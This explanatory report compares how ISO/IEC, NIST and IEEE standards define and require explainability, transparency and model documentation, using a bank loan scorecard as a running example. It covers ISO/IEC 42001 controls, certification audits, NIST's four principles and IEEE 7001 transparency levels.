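# Explainability and transparency requirements in AI management standards and model documentation

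## What do standards mean by explainability, interpretability and transparency?

AI management standards are published rules for managing how an organisation builds, buys and uses artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write many of them through a joint committee. These standards and a growing number of laws require organisations to inform people about their AI systems and sometimes to explain what the systems produce. Organisations do this through documents such as explainability plans, instructions for use, and model cards, which are short reports on trained models. Explainability, interpretability and transparency each name part of this duty, but standards bodies disagree on the boundaries between them.

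### One refused loan

When a bank uses a machine-learning model to score loan applications, an applicant it turns down wants to know what counted against her and whether she can do anything about it. The loan officer has to decide how far to trust the score before signing the refusal letter, and must be able to explain the decision if she calls. An auditor looks across thousands of similar cases to find out what drives refusals overall and whether they affect one group more than another. A regulator wants proof that the bank understood the model before putting it into use. The OCC (2026), the US supervisor of national banks, gives its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in credit decisions and other business. One component covers documentation and auditability, and another covers reporting and transparency.

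No single explanation will suit every audience. ISO/IEC's technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (TS 6254, 2025) contrasts a loan applicant with a developer. The developer can modify the system, so an explanation of its inner workings is useful to him, though it may mean nothing to the applicant. She gets more from an explanation that picks out things she can understand and control. TS 6254 allows such an explanation to "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness", where faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what caused the output. A bank that does this gives the applicant an explanation she can understand and act on, but it may not fully reflect what caused the decision.

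### Transparency and explainability

ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) restates the definition of transparency from the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989: appropriate information about a system "is made available to relevant stakeholders". A stakeholder, which management standards also call an interested party, is anyone who can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or believe themselves affected. This includes the refused applicant, as well as a neighbour who wrongly suspects that the model gives lower scores to everyone on their street.

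ISO/IEC TS 6254 states that the appropriate information can include a system's performance, limitations, components, design choices and data sources. It also warns that careless disclosure can breach security, privacy or confidentiality. This information describes the system in general, so a bank could publish it in detail and still be unable to tell an applicant why she was turned down.

TS 6254 borrows the definition, changing only "made available" to the stricter "communicated". A document on a web page that nobody visits is available, but it would be hard to argue that the bank has communicated it. ISO/IEC apply the separate idea of organisational transparency to an organisation's activities and decisions, such as who approved the scoring model and on what evidence.

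Under ISO/IEC's 2025 definition, an AI system is explainable if it lets "a given human audience" understand the reasons for its behaviour, so a system can only be explainable to a particular audience. The older definition in ISO/IEC 22989 was looser. ITI (2022), a trade association for technology companies, restates it as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. A printed list of top factors might meet the older definition because people in general can understand it, but fail the 2025 one for a particular applicant who can't.

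"Behaviour" is also broad, covering both single decisions and statistical patterns across all of a system's decisions. The applicant's question and the auditor's question about ten thousand refusals are therefore both about explainability. A "decision" can be a sentence or an image, so the same vocabulary applies to chatbots and image generators. TS 6254 expressly excludes transparency from its concept of explainability.

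### Rationale and justification

TS 6254 distinguishes two kinds of reasons in that definition. A *rationale* is the information, or the analysis of it, on which the system based its decision. Someone who gives a rationale is claiming that certain causes affected the process that led to the decision. A *justification* is information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision over the alternatives, and giving one involves no claim about what caused the decision.

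Suppose the bank's model is a simple scorecard. Every applicant starts with 100 points. Applicants lose 30 points for a change of address in the past year and 20 for a bank account less than two years old, and anyone who ends up below 60 is refused. The applicant has just moved and has a new account, so she scores 50. Her debt repayments also take 52 per cent of her income, and the bank's written lending policy calls for refusal above 45 per cent. The loan officer looks through her file and writes that her debts are too high.

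Everything in his letter is true. Under the bank's policy, her debts are enough reason to refuse her application, which is all a justification has to supply. But the model didn't use her debts. If she pays them off and applies again next month, she will score 50 again and be refused. With an older account, she would have scored 70 and passed. The rationale was her move combined with her new account, and the letter mentions neither.

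Justifications are still useful. ISO/IEC note that people who act on a system's output commonly want to be able to defend their actions to others, and the loan officer is in that position. But a justification cannot show that the system decided for the right reasons, which TS 6254 names as one of the objectives of explainability. An auditor who sees only the letter will find the lending decision sensible, but may well object after seeing from the rationale that the model penalises people for moving house.

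TS 6254 counts either kind as a "reason", so a supplier who provides only sound justifications can call a system explainable under the definition. A buyer who writes "explainable as defined in TS 6254" into a contract without specifying which kind of reason is required lets the supplier choose.

Testing an explanation against the model's decisions helps show whether it describes how the model works, but doesn't prove that it does. ISO/IEC use the term *behavioural accuracy* for how well the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. If heavily indebted people at this bank also tend to move often, the rule "refuse above 45 per cent" will predict the scorecard's refusals fairly well, even though it is the wrong account of how the scorecard works.

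### Explanations, interpretations and two sorts of black box

In TS 6254, an *explanation* is the result of expressing a rationale or justification in a way that humans can understand. An *interpretation* is the result of a person understanding a rationale or justification. The bank's letter is an explanation, and what the applicant understands from it is her interpretation. People can also reach an interpretation without an explanation, as when an officer reads the scorecard and understands the rationale from the two deductions.

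Either can be local or global. A *local* explanation describes how the model reached a single prediction, here 30 points lost for the move and 20 for the account. A *global* explanation describes how the model determines its predictions in general, and for this bank the scorecard would be enough. The applicant needs the local explanation, while the auditor will usually start from the global one because even a large set of individual letters would not describe the whole model.

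The scorecard has what ISO/IEC call *intrinsic interpretability*, because its structure holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. According to a note in the definition, a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible, so a company does not make a large neural network interpretable just by publishing all its parameters. For such models, analysts mostly rely on *post hoc explanations*, which they build by analysing a model after its training.

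People use "black box" for two different obstacles, which TS 6254 names separately. An *opaque box* lacks intrinsic interpretability, while a *closed box* gives outsiders only its outputs. If the bank replaces its scorecard with a neural network that it runs on its own machines, the network is opaque but not closed, because staff can inspect every parameter but understand very little. If the bank instead rents the old scorecard from a vendor whose online service returns only a score, it has a closed box, even though the model inside is easy to understand. Better contract terms could give the bank access to the rented scorecard, but they would not help with the neural network, for which the bank would need post hoc analysis or a different kind of model.

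### Where NIST disagrees

Many organisations use the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) alongside the ISO and IEC standards, but its definitions differ from theirs. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of its designed purpose. According to NIST, transparency can show what happened in the system, explainability how it made a decision, and interpretability why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user.

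The two definitions conflict because TS 6254 places the reasons for a system's behaviour, the "why", under explainability, while NIST places them under interpretability and uses explainability for the mechanism. A vendor who gives the bank an accurate diagram of a neural network's layers could fairly claim to have addressed explainability in NIST's sense. The same diagram would not meet the TS 6254 definition for the applicant, who cannot learn the reason for the decision from it. ISO/IEC acknowledge that some people call their concept "interpretability" and use "explainability" for something else, but they choose not to distinguish the two terms. Outside the two frameworks, interpretability most often means something close to intrinsic interpretability, which is how far a person can understand a model's decision process from the model itself.

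ITI's paper uses the terms inconsistently. ITI first says, citing ISO/IEC 22989, that explainability answers "why" a system made its decision. A few lines later, it offers a "helpful conceptual distinction" in which explainability is more about the how and interpretability more about the cause. ITI also complains that the European Commission's proposed AI Act used transparency in one article to mean something like interpretability and in another to mean telling people that they are dealing with an AI.

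ISO/IEC concede in the introduction to TS 6254 that the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency". They use explainability as an umbrella term so that organisations can find suitable methods whichever label a regulation uses. This is practical for choosing methods, but it does not establish what a given regulation means by its terms. NIST is revising its framework, so its position in the disagreement may change. The name of the technology is also changing in the United States, where an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay unchanged for now. The OCC accordingly refer to banks' use of "SI".

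### Four kinds of rule

How much any of these definitions matters to the bank depends on the kind of document it appears in.

A management-system standard covers how an organisation sets policies, assigns duties and checks its own work. ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI. These standards work largely through controls, which are measures, such as a process or a document, that an organisation adopts to change or limit a risk. The bank might satisfy a control on informing applicants by appointing someone to decide who needs which explanation, and then checking whether the letters go out.

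Technical specifications and guidance supply methods and vocabulary. ISO uses the label "technical specification" for subjects that are still developing or on which full agreement is not yet possible. Some specifications contain requirements, but the stated scope of TS 6254 is to describe approaches that "can be used" and give guidance on when they apply. The bank would use it to choose an explanation method.

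A product requirement applies to the system itself. For example, "The scoring system must return the main reasons for each refusal" concerns only what the system returns, not the bank's procedures. The bank could therefore fail this test with an exemplary management system or pass it with virtually none.

The bank must obey the law whether or not it has agreed to, but standards are voluntary until a statute, a regulator or a contract makes them binding. Companies remained free to ignore the transparency taxonomy even after the European standards body CEN approved it as a European standard. The approval required only the national standards organisations of 34 countries to adopt the taxonomy and withdraw conflicting national standards by May 2026.

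### "Shall", "should" and who vouches for it

ISO and IEC drafting rules use "shall" for a requirement, which an organisation must meet before it can claim to conform, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility. If a standard reads "the organisation shall inform applicants of the reasons for refusal", a bank that sends refusals without reasons does not conform. If the verb were "should", the same bank could conform, though an auditor might ask why it chose not to give reasons. A "shall" in a voluntary standard binds only those who claim to follow the document, whereas in a statute it usually creates a legal duty.

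A statement of conformity is issued through *attestation*, which ISO/IEC define as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated fulfilment of specified requirements. Attestation is called declaration, or self-declaration, when an organisation makes the statement about itself, and certification when an independent body makes it. The standards have no special term for attestation by a customer who inspects a supplier. An independent body has less reason to be lenient, but ISO/IEC note that no attestation by itself amounts to a contractual or legal guarantee.

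Every attestation also has a scope, which can be a product, a process, a person or a whole organisation. A certificate for the bank's AI management system covers how the bank runs its AI work. That certificate and the applicant's letter about excessive debt could both be in order, and the model could still lower her score for moving house.

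## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require organisations to document and explain?

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard for any organisation that provides or uses products or services built on AI. Clauses 4 to 10 set out how the organisation must run its management system, from assigning responsibility and assessing risks to auditing its own work and correcting problems. Annex A adds 38 controls, and the organisation selects the ones it needs. The word "explain" does not appear in any of these clauses or controls. An organisation that follows the standard may still have to explain its systems, but that duty will come from its own decisions or from a law or contract.

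Suppose the bank with the lending scorecard wants certification. It runs two AI systems, the scorecard and a model that forecasts its offices' electricity use. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces the international text without deviations, and its clauses set out the steps the bank must take.

### Who is owed what

The bank first determines its role for each system, as clause 4.1 requires. It both developed and uses the scorecard, and loan applicants are "AI subjects". According to a note in the clause, an organisation's roles can determine which controls apply to it and to what extent. If the bank had rented the scorecard from a vendor, it would have less to write about the model's design, but under the guidance in Annex B, it should make sure the vendor provided adequate documentation.

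Clause 4.1 also requires the bank to determine the outside issues that affect its management system, such as legal requirements. These include any law that entitles refused applicants to reasons for the decision.

Next, under clause 4.2, the bank must determine which interested parties are relevant, what they require, and which of those requirements the management system will address. The standard defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory". An applicant's wish to know why the bank turned her down can therefore count as a requirement even if no law supports it, provided lenders customarily give reasons. But the bank decides which requirements to address, so it could record the applicant's expectation and choose not to meet it, unless a law or contract required an explanation.

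### Assessing risks and impacts

The bank's risk assessment (clause 6.1.2) must cover possible consequences for the bank, individuals and societies. The bank compares the level of each risk with its own criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Annex C, which is informative, lists lack of transparency and explainability as a possible source of risk.

Suppose the bank finds that applicants who don't know why they were refused will reapply and be refused again, and that its staff cannot answer their complaints. It rates this risk as unacceptable. A competitor with the same scorecard might accept the risk because refused applicants can borrow elsewhere. The competitor would still conform to ISO/IEC 42001, provided designated managers approved the decision and were therefore responsible for it.

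The bank has less freedom over the impact assessment. Clause 6.1.4 requires it to determine how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. The bank must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. Annex B advises considering whether a system affects people's legal position or life opportunities, and its examples of possible societal effects include access to loans. It also lists transparency and explainability among the areas an assessment can cover.

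The applicant may never see any of this, because the bank does not have to share the result. Where appropriate, the result "can be made available" to interested parties that the organisation itself defines.

A separate document, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on carrying out an impact assessment and fitting it into an AI management system. ISO (2025) published it on 28 May 2025. The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), includes a taxonomy of harms and benefits that covers transparency, and an assessment template in Annex E. ISO/IEC 42005 also helps organisations distinguish the two assessments that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, which cover much the same harms. techUK's *Why consider AI system impact assessments* explains that an impact assessment identifies foreseeable impacts, while a risk assessment sets strategies for mitigating them. The bank's impact assessment would record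 that people refused without a reason cannot correct a mistake in their file, and its risk assessment would set out what to do about that. The bank can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without using ISO/IEC 42005.

### Choosing controls and leaving them out

Under clause 6.1.3, which covers risk treatment, the bank first determines every control it needs to treat its risks. It then compares these controls with Annex A to check that it has not missed any necessary ones, and identifies any further controls it needs that are not in Annex A. Finally, it records the necessary controls in a statement of applicability, with its reasons for including or excluding controls.

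An extract from the bank's statement might look like this:

| Control | Lending scorecard | Electricity forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.7 Technical documentation | Included: loan officers and the regulator need different documents | Included: maintenance staff need it |
| A.8.2 Information for users | Included: officers must know when to override a score | Included: building managers must know the error rate |
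| A.8.3 External reporting | Included: the scorecard can harm applicants | Excluded: the risk assessment found no effect on outsiders |
| A.8.5 Information for interested parties | Included: lending law creates duties | Excluded: no law or contract requires any reporting |
| Bank's own control: reasons for refusal | Included: applicants cannot contest a refusal without them | Not relevant |

The two exclusions rest on grounds that clause 6.1.3 gives as examples: the control is unnecessary according to the risk assessment, or no external requirement makes it mandatory. A note allows exclusions for specific systems, so the bank can drop external reporting for the electricity forecast while keeping it for lending. Annex A states that organisations need not use all of its controls.

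The bank's duty to explain appears only in the bottom row. The bank had to write that control itself because Annex A has none on giving people the reasons for individual decisions. The competitor that accepted the risk would have no such row, and it would not have to justify the omission, because a statement of applicability only has to account for the controls in Annex A and any the organisation has added.

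Annex B gives guidance on implementing every control in Annex A. The annex is formally normative, but nearly all of its guidance uses "should" or "can". The bank must consider the guidance, but it does not have to record or justify which parts it follows.

### What the relevant controls require

Control A.6.2.7 requires the organisation to determine what technical documentation each relevant category of interested party needs, and to provide it in an appropriate form. According to Annex B, the documentation can include:

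- the system's purpose and instructions for using it
- technical assumptions, and limits such as acceptable error rates
- design choices, information about the data, and validation records
- the impact assessment, and changes made while the system is running.

The advice is firmer on quality. It recommends that documentation be accurate and up to date, and that managers approve it. The bank might give its loan officers two pages of documentation and its regulator two hundred, and either version could include a model card. The control lists users, partners and supervisory authorities as examples of interested parties. It does not mention the people a system makes decisions about, but the list begins with "such as", so it could include them.

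A.8.2 requires the organisation to determine and provide "the necessary information to users". At the bank, the users are the loan officers, and an applicant, who does not use the scorecard, may not count as one. Annex B describes it as critical that users can understand when they are dealing with an AI system and how the system works. It suggests telling them how and when to override the system, how accurate it is, and what relevant harms the impact assessment found.

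"How the system works" comes close to a global explanation. With the scorecard, the bank could give its officers the list of deductions, but with a large neural network it could probably give only a general description. Annex B adds two recommendations that would give an auditor something definite to check. The bank should document its criteria for deciding what to tell users, and it should validate that the information reaches them and is complete, current and accurate.

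Control A.8.3 helps the refused applicant more than any of the other information controls. It requires the organisation to give interested parties a way to report adverse impacts. Annex B offers unfairness as an example of such an impact but gives almost no other guidance. The control does not oblige the bank to answer her. Annex B gives more detailed guidance on staff who raise concerns. For control A.3.3, it describes eight functions of a reporting mechanism, including qualified people to run it, powers to investigate, protection from reprisals and a response within an appropriate time.

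A.8.4 requires organisations to have a plan for communicating incidents to users. If a software update made a bank's credit scorecard wrongly deduct 30 points from people who hadn't moved house, the bank would need a plan for telling the loan officers who use it. Annex B advises organisations to understand their obligations to notify users and other interested parties, and notes that laws and contracts can specify which incidents to report, to which authorities, how quickly and in what detail. Wrongly refused applicants will hear about the error only if one of those obligations, or the bank's own plan, covers them.

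A.8.5 is titled "Information for interested parties", but it only requires the organisation to determine and document its obligations to report information about the system. A list of obligations would satisfy that wording, and the list need not mention applicants if no law or contract gives them a right to information. Annex B deals mainly with regulators and customers, who might receive technical documentation, information about risks, impact assessment results or logs.

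The controls in A.9 concern the organisation as a user of AI. A.9.2 requires documented processes for responsible use, and Annex B suggests considering matters such as approvals, costs, sourcing rules and legal requirements. A.9.3 requires the organisation to document objectives to guide responsible use. Annex B gives nine example objectives, listing transparency and explainability separately, and advises the organisation to put mechanisms in place for those it chooses. These mechanisms can include reviewers with authority to override the system. The organisation can also consider whether automated decision-making is appropriate.

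A.9.4 requires the organisation to ensure that people use the system in line with its intended uses and its documentation. If the bank's documents describe the scorecard as a tool for personal loans, a branch that uses it to score small businesses breaks this control. Annex B recommends keeping event logs or other records that can demonstrate proper use. The control is less effective if the documentation states the intended use vaguely, because fewer uses would then violate it.

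### Does any model have to be explainable?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to decide what its AI systems need, document those decisions and communicate what it has decided to communicate. Clause 7.4, on communication, is typical. It requires the organisation to determine what it will communicate, when, with whom and how, but does not prescribe the content.

According to the standard's introduction, a lack of transparency or explainability "can warrant different safeguards" if it raises more concerns than the traditional way of doing the task. A bank with an opaque neural network could, for example, have an officer review every refusal instead of making the network more transparent.

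Annex C lists transparency and explainability together as one of eleven potential objectives, and the organisation determines which objectives are relevant. The annex's description of explainability follows the older, looser definition from ISO/IEC 22989. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the guidance on data management mentions the ability to explain how data determine an output, but only "if the system requires transparency and explainability".

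The guidance on verification and validation (B.6.2.4) comes closest to an explanation test. It suggests that an organisation's evaluation criteria should include ways to assess whether people who make decisions based on the outputs, or are subject to those decisions, "can adequately interpret" the outputs. This covers the applicant as well as the loan officer. However, it is only advice, and the bank would decide what counts as adequate.

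NIST's crosswalk, a table matching its own framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, points to the same gap. One outcome in the NIST framework is that the AI model "is explained, validated, and documented" and that people interpret its output in context. The crosswalk matches this outcome to guidance on data provenance, deployment, technical documentation and information for users, none of which is about explaining a model. It leaves out the validation guidance, which fits the outcome better than any of these four, so an organisation that relied on the table alone could miss the most useful passage.

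Explainability becomes binding under the standard if a law or contract requires it, because the bank's AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. The bank can also bind itself by setting an explainability objective, since Clause 6.2 requires AI objectives to be documented, monitored and, if practicable, measurable. If the objective is that refused applicants should be able to name the main reason for their refusal, the bank has to track whether they can.

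CEN approved the text of ISO (2023) as a European standard on 13 March 2026 "without any modification", so the European edition has the same requirements. National standards organisations had until September 2026 to adopt it. Adoption does not make it a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of compliance with EU law. A different standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that the EU's AI Act requires of some providers.

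### What an auditor checks

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is optional, and independent certification bodies carry out the audits. ISO (2025) set the rules for these bodies in ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for auditing management systems. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that BSI, the UK's national standards body, saw the new rules as a way to avoid a "wild west" of unchecked vendors.

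An audit starts largely with documents. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a note from a certification body to its clients, lists items for the first-stage review, including the scope of the management system, the risk assessment and choice of controls, the statement of applicability, communications plans and internal audit records. The auditor then reports any problems for the client to fix before the second visit. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* (2025), written by the advisory firm BARR Advisory, says auditors check that the organisation has adopted the controls it needs and can justify the ones it left out. At the bank, an auditor would probably ask for evidence that the electricity forecast affects no outsiders. She would also want to see that refusal letters contain reasons, because the bank made that a control.

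ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have education equivalent to university level and at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. Auditors also need at least 24 hours of relevant audit training and recent auditing experience. As a group, the audit team must know every control in Annex A and how organisations implement it, and must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the management system.

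The required knowledge covers impact assessment, data quality, bias and ISO/IEC 42005, but does not specifically include methods for explaining models. Until the end of 2027, a prospective team leader can substitute three information-security audits for the three AI management audits that ISO would otherwise require, because experienced people are in short supply.

Under the independence rules, a certification body may not advise its certification clients on managing AI or risk, recommend specific solutions to them or carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections". It may point out an opportunity for improvement. The auditor could therefore tell the bank that its refusal letters look weak, but could not recommend a particular explanation method. NABCB accredits certification bodies in India, and its checklist for assessing them, *Checklist for Document Review Report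 for AIMS 42006* (2026), repeats these bans clause by clause.

Auditors do not always need access to the model itself. Before the audit, the client reports any material that it cannot show the audit team because it is confidential or sensitive. ISO gives source code and raw data as examples. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it can, a bank may receive a certificate without any auditor having looked at the code of its scorecard. Otherwise, the audit must wait until the client arranges access.

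### What a certificate proves

The certificate shows that an independent body found that the bank's management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 within a stated scope. The management system can cover only part of a larger company, in which case "organisation" throughout the standard means only that part. For example, an AI developer could certify the division that sells a chatbot to businesses and leave out its other products.

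ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to name the version of the statement of applicability on which it is based, and to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The bank can advertise a certified management system but cannot put a certification label on the scorecard. Similarly, a note specifies that the insurance a certification body carries is for damage from breaches of organisational obligations and "is not product liability".

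Certification can therefore be criticised for testing process rather than understanding. The letter that blamed the applicant's debts, when the scorecard had actually penalised her for moving house and having a new account, could pass an audit. If the bank's control reads "every refusal letter shall give a reason in plain language", an auditor could sample fifty such letters and find a plain reason in each. The auditor would also find that a manager had approved the template and that the officers had been trained. The bank would conform even though its letters had given all fifty applicants the wrong reason for their refusal.

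A working process should still catch this eventually. The applicant pays off her debts, applies again, is refused again and complains through the channel that A.8.3 requires. Clause 8.1 requires the bank to monitor whether its controls are effective. If the complaint exposes a nonconformity, clause 10.2 requires the bank to find the cause, look for similar cases and take any corrective action needed. The management system also requires a new risk assessment whenever a significant change occurs. A single technical test of the scorecard would not provide this protection after the next software update.

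This is a good argument for having a management system, but it depends on the bank writing the right criterion. If the control requires only a plain reason, the misleading letter is not a nonconformity, and her complaint looks like an ordinary disagreement about lending policy. Following the advice to test whether people can interpret the outputs might not help either, because applicants would find the letter about debt clear. The audit would find the fault only if the bank's control required the stated reason to match the points the scorecard deducted. ISO/IEC 42001 permits such a control but does not require it.

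Anyone relying on the certificate should therefore read the statement of applicability it names and ask how the bank tests the controls listed there. A large corporate customer can probably insist on both. The applicant is in a weaker position, because the bank only has to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate".

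## What do other technical and government standards ask for?

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the bank decides what its refusal letters must explain. Several other documents could help it decide. Some only list topics to cover, while others describe features that a tester could look for in the running system. A fair test of each document is whether following it would have stopped the bank from blaming the applicant's debts in the misleading letter.

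### Four levels of information

ISO/IEC 12792, the 45-page transparency taxonomy, sorts the information that an organisation might give about an AI system into four levels. The elements below come from the standard, and the last column shows what the bank might write.

| Level | Some of the elements | Possible entry for the scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Consumer needs, labour practices, environmental disclosures | Refused applicants need to know how to contest a decision |
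| System | Intended purposes, functional limitations, precluded uses, comparison with alternative systems | Cannot tell why someone moved house; not for scoring small businesses |
| Model | Features extracted from input data, dependence on other models, functional correctness | Uses time at current address and age of bank account |
| Dataset | Data provenance, biases and limitations, maintenance | Repayment records of past borrowers, so nothing on people the bank refused |

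Datasets have their own level because one dataset can serve several AI systems with different purposes, as ISO/IEC explain in a 2024 draft of the standard. If the bank also trained a mortgage model on its repayment records, it could describe the records once and attach the description to both models.

The taxonomy describes what each element means and how it bears on the objectives of different stakeholders, but it does not set how much of this to disclose. In the draft, organisations "can" consider all four levels for a given system but do not have to. The published edition adds a clause on constraints on disclosure. ISO/IEC intend the taxonomy as a basis for standards for particular technologies, industries or regions, and any minimum for disclosure would have to come from those.

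The bank could therefore complete every entry accurately and still send the misleading letter, since the entries describe the scorecard and not the decision about one applicant. The entries would still help an auditor, because the model-level entry lists the two features the scorecard uses, and debt is not one of them. Anyone who compared that entry with the letter would see that the letter's stated reason could not be the real one.

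### NIST's outcomes and suggested actions

NIST's risk management framework describes outcomes that an organisation should reach and leaves the method open. Two of them concern transparency and explanation. Under MEASURE 2.8, the organisation examines and documents the risks associated with transparency and accountability. Under MEASURE 2.9, it explains, validates and documents the model, and interprets the system's output in context. Neither specifies who should receive the explanation or how good it has to be, so an auditor relying only on this wording would find it hard to fail an organisation.

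Most of the detail is in the Playbook, a companion guide to the framework. For MEASURE 2.8, NIST suggests keeping audit logs and statistics on how often staff override the system, how many errors and complaints people report, and how long the organisation takes to respond. It also suggests recording "go" and "no-go" decisions by the people accountable for them. An outsider can easily check whether the bank has these figures. A run of similar complaints might also expose the misleading letter.

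For MEASURE 2.9, NIST suggests using inherently explainable models, such as decision trees and rule-based models, when possible. The scorecard is already inherently explainable. For more complex models, NIST suggests using several explanation methods and testing the results, because explanations "may not accurately summarize complex systems". The properties to test include consistency, resistance to manipulation and fidelity, which is how closely the explanation matches the model.

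A simple fidelity test would show that the letter is wrong. The bank would set the debts in the applicant's file to zero and run the scorecard again. She would still score 50, so debt cannot have been the reason.

NIST also suggests asking end users and people who might be affected, before deployment, whether explanations are accurate, clear and understandable. The applicant knows whether she understands the letter, but she can't tell whether it is accurate unless she can see the scorecard. The bank would need to test both accuracy and clarity, with different people carrying out each test.

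In the governance part of the Playbook, NIST lists what an organisation's documentation policy should address: the business justification for the system, the alternatives the organisation evaluated, its assumptions and limitations, test results, and contact details for the people involved. It also suggests an inventory of model documentation, with regular reviews of whether the documents are complete and usable. The organisation should have a policy on publishing material such as impact assessments and audits, but NIST lets it decide what to publish.

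None of this is compulsory. One question NIST suggests documenting is what level of explainability the system's purpose requires, so the organisation itself decides how much is enough, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001.

According to the current online version of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told NIST in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion when revising the framework. Explanation and documentation are not among these topics, so the framework's outcomes on both could stay unchanged, but NIST had not published a new text by August 2026. NIST plans to update the Playbook after the framework.

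### The four principles of NISTIR 8312

NISTIR 8312, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, is a NIST research report from September 2021, and the Playbook lists that edition among its references. It comes closer than the framework to naming what is wrong with the bank's letter. Its principles describe an explainable system:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes.
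- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

If the bank's letter counts as the scorecard's explanation, it satisfies the first principle, which does not itself require correct reasons. It also satisfies the second, because the applicant can understand a sentence about debt. It fails the third, explanation accuracy, so a buyer who wants accurate reasons would do better to cite that principle in the contract than the looser TS 6254 definition.

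The accuracy of an explanation is separate from the accuracy of the decision. The applicant might well have defaulted, in which case the scorecard's decision was right even though the bank explained it wrongly. Conversely, a letter that correctly reported the 30 points and the 20 points would be accurate even if she would have repaid in full.

The second and third principles can conflict, as comprehension and faithfulness can in TS 6254. To address this, the report lets the amount of detail vary with the audience. A short explanation can leave things out and still be accurate, as long as what remains is true of the system. The principles don't conflict for the scorecard, because two short sentences about the deductions would be both complete and easy to understand.

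Under the fourth principle, the system itself should flag cases outside its knowledge limits, whereas the other documents mostly call for a written statement of limits. Suppose a loan applicant has just arrived from abroad and has never had a bank account in the country. The scorecard could treat the missing account as a new one and deduct 20 points. To follow the principle, it would instead have to flag that it was not built for such a case and pass the file to an officer.

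The principles are more precise than the framework's outcomes, but they set no thresholds. A tester would still have to decide how many explanations to sample and how many wrong ones to tolerate.

### A draft standard with one compulsory field

NIST is also preparing a standard for the documents that organisations publish about their models and datasets. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out the first public draft, which NIST released in July 2026. NIST took comments until 16 September and plans to revise the draft. It will then submit the text to the US committee that works with ISO and IEC on AI, so the draft could eventually become an international standard.

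Here an organisation can claim that a document conforms, and an outsider can check the claim. Anyone who makes the claim must state whether the document follows the basic template or a more detailed version, called a profile. The contents of any template field included in the document must match the field's description.

But only one of the eight main fields in the basic template for models is compulsory. It has to contain enough information to identify the model, so a page that read only "Consumer lending scorecard, version 3" could conform. The field on governance is recommended, and those on intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation and maintenance are optional.

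The default profile for models adds more detailed fields, including one on explainability and interpretability. This field covers any efforts to ensure that people can understand how the model produces its outputs and reason about what would have changed them. The refused applicant, for example, would be able to work out that an older account would have raised her score to 70. The field is optional in this profile as well. Amironesei and Dunietz also recommend that the document be accurate, clearly written and regularly updated.

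Much would depend on who writes further profiles, since any interested party can write one. A profile can make an optional field compulsory or add new requirements, but it cannot relax the basic template. For example, a banking regulator could publish a profile for credit models requiring lenders to describe how they tested the reasons they give for refusals. A lender claiming to follow it could no longer leave that field blank.

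The draft recommends that organisations get feedback from their readers, including through user testing, to the extent that their own objectives call for it. This recommendation does not oblige them to check that readers understood. Organisations that can't easily speak to readers directly can use surveys and industry publications instead.

The NIST draft doesn't cover whole AI systems, because NIST considers documentation practices for them less mature. A conforming document for a chatbot could therefore describe the language model but leave out the separate filters that block some of its answers. The draft doesn't cover refusal letters either, since its templates describe models and datasets in general.

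### Transparency levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021 is a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association. It applies to software, robots and vehicles. It defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 so that testers can measure it, with a separate scale for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

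In outline, the levels for users are:

1. The user receives accessible documentation, with general principles of operation and examples of how the system should behave in particular situations.
2. The user can practise with interactive training material.
3. The user can ask the system for a brief, immediate explanation of what it has just done.
4. The user can ask the system what it would do in a given situation.
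5. The system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user's needs and circumstances.

At the bank, the users are the loan officers. To check level 1, a tester would look in the manual for worked examples, and could run a few to see whether the scorecard behaves as described. For level 3, the tester would score a made-up applicant, ask for an explanation, and check whether it appears immediately and is about that applicant.

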